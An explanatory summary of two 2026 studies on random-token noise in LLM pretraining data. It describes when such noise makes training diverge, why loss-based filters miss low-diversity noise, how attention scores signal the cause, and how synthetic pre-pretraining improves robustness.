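Pretraining uses far more text than anyone can check. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, running each setting 20 times. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged. Divergence became more likely with more noise and especially with more layers. With only 5% noise, a 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs.

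A 2025 study had found only modest harm from noise and no divergence, but it drew the random tokens from the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found that noise drawn from a small set of tokens is more dangerous, and the worst noise they tested used only five distinct tokens.

A filter based on the loss could easily miss this kind of noise. Suppose 55% of the tokens are noise and the model has learned only how often each noise token occurs. If the noise is split evenly among five distinct tokens, each has a probability of 11% and a loss of 2.2, which is unremarkable for ordinary text. If it is spread evenly over all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each noise token has a loss of 12.8. Capping or trimming would mainly catch this second kind of noise, which is less harmful.

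The attention scores inside the model are a better warning sign. Zhang and colleagues found that training with noisy data became unstable when the largest score at step 1,000 exceeded about 1,800, whereas the threshold was about 4,000 when the cause was too high a learning rate. The size of the scores can therefore help engineers decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

Automatic filters for web text can mistake useful rare documents for poor ones. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, instead train the model briefly on sequences from 1,000 small neural networks with random weights before training it on noisy text. These sequences look like noise but contain patterns that the model can learn.

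With 15% noise in the later text, a prepared model with a billion parameters needed 49% fewer text tokens than an unprepared one to reach the same loss. Training first on completely random tokens gave almost no benefit, so the patterns in the preparatory data matter. During the noisy stage, the prepared model gradually reduced the attention between corrupted tokens. The method changes only the starting weights and uses neither an example's loss nor its rank, so it does not discard rare documents.
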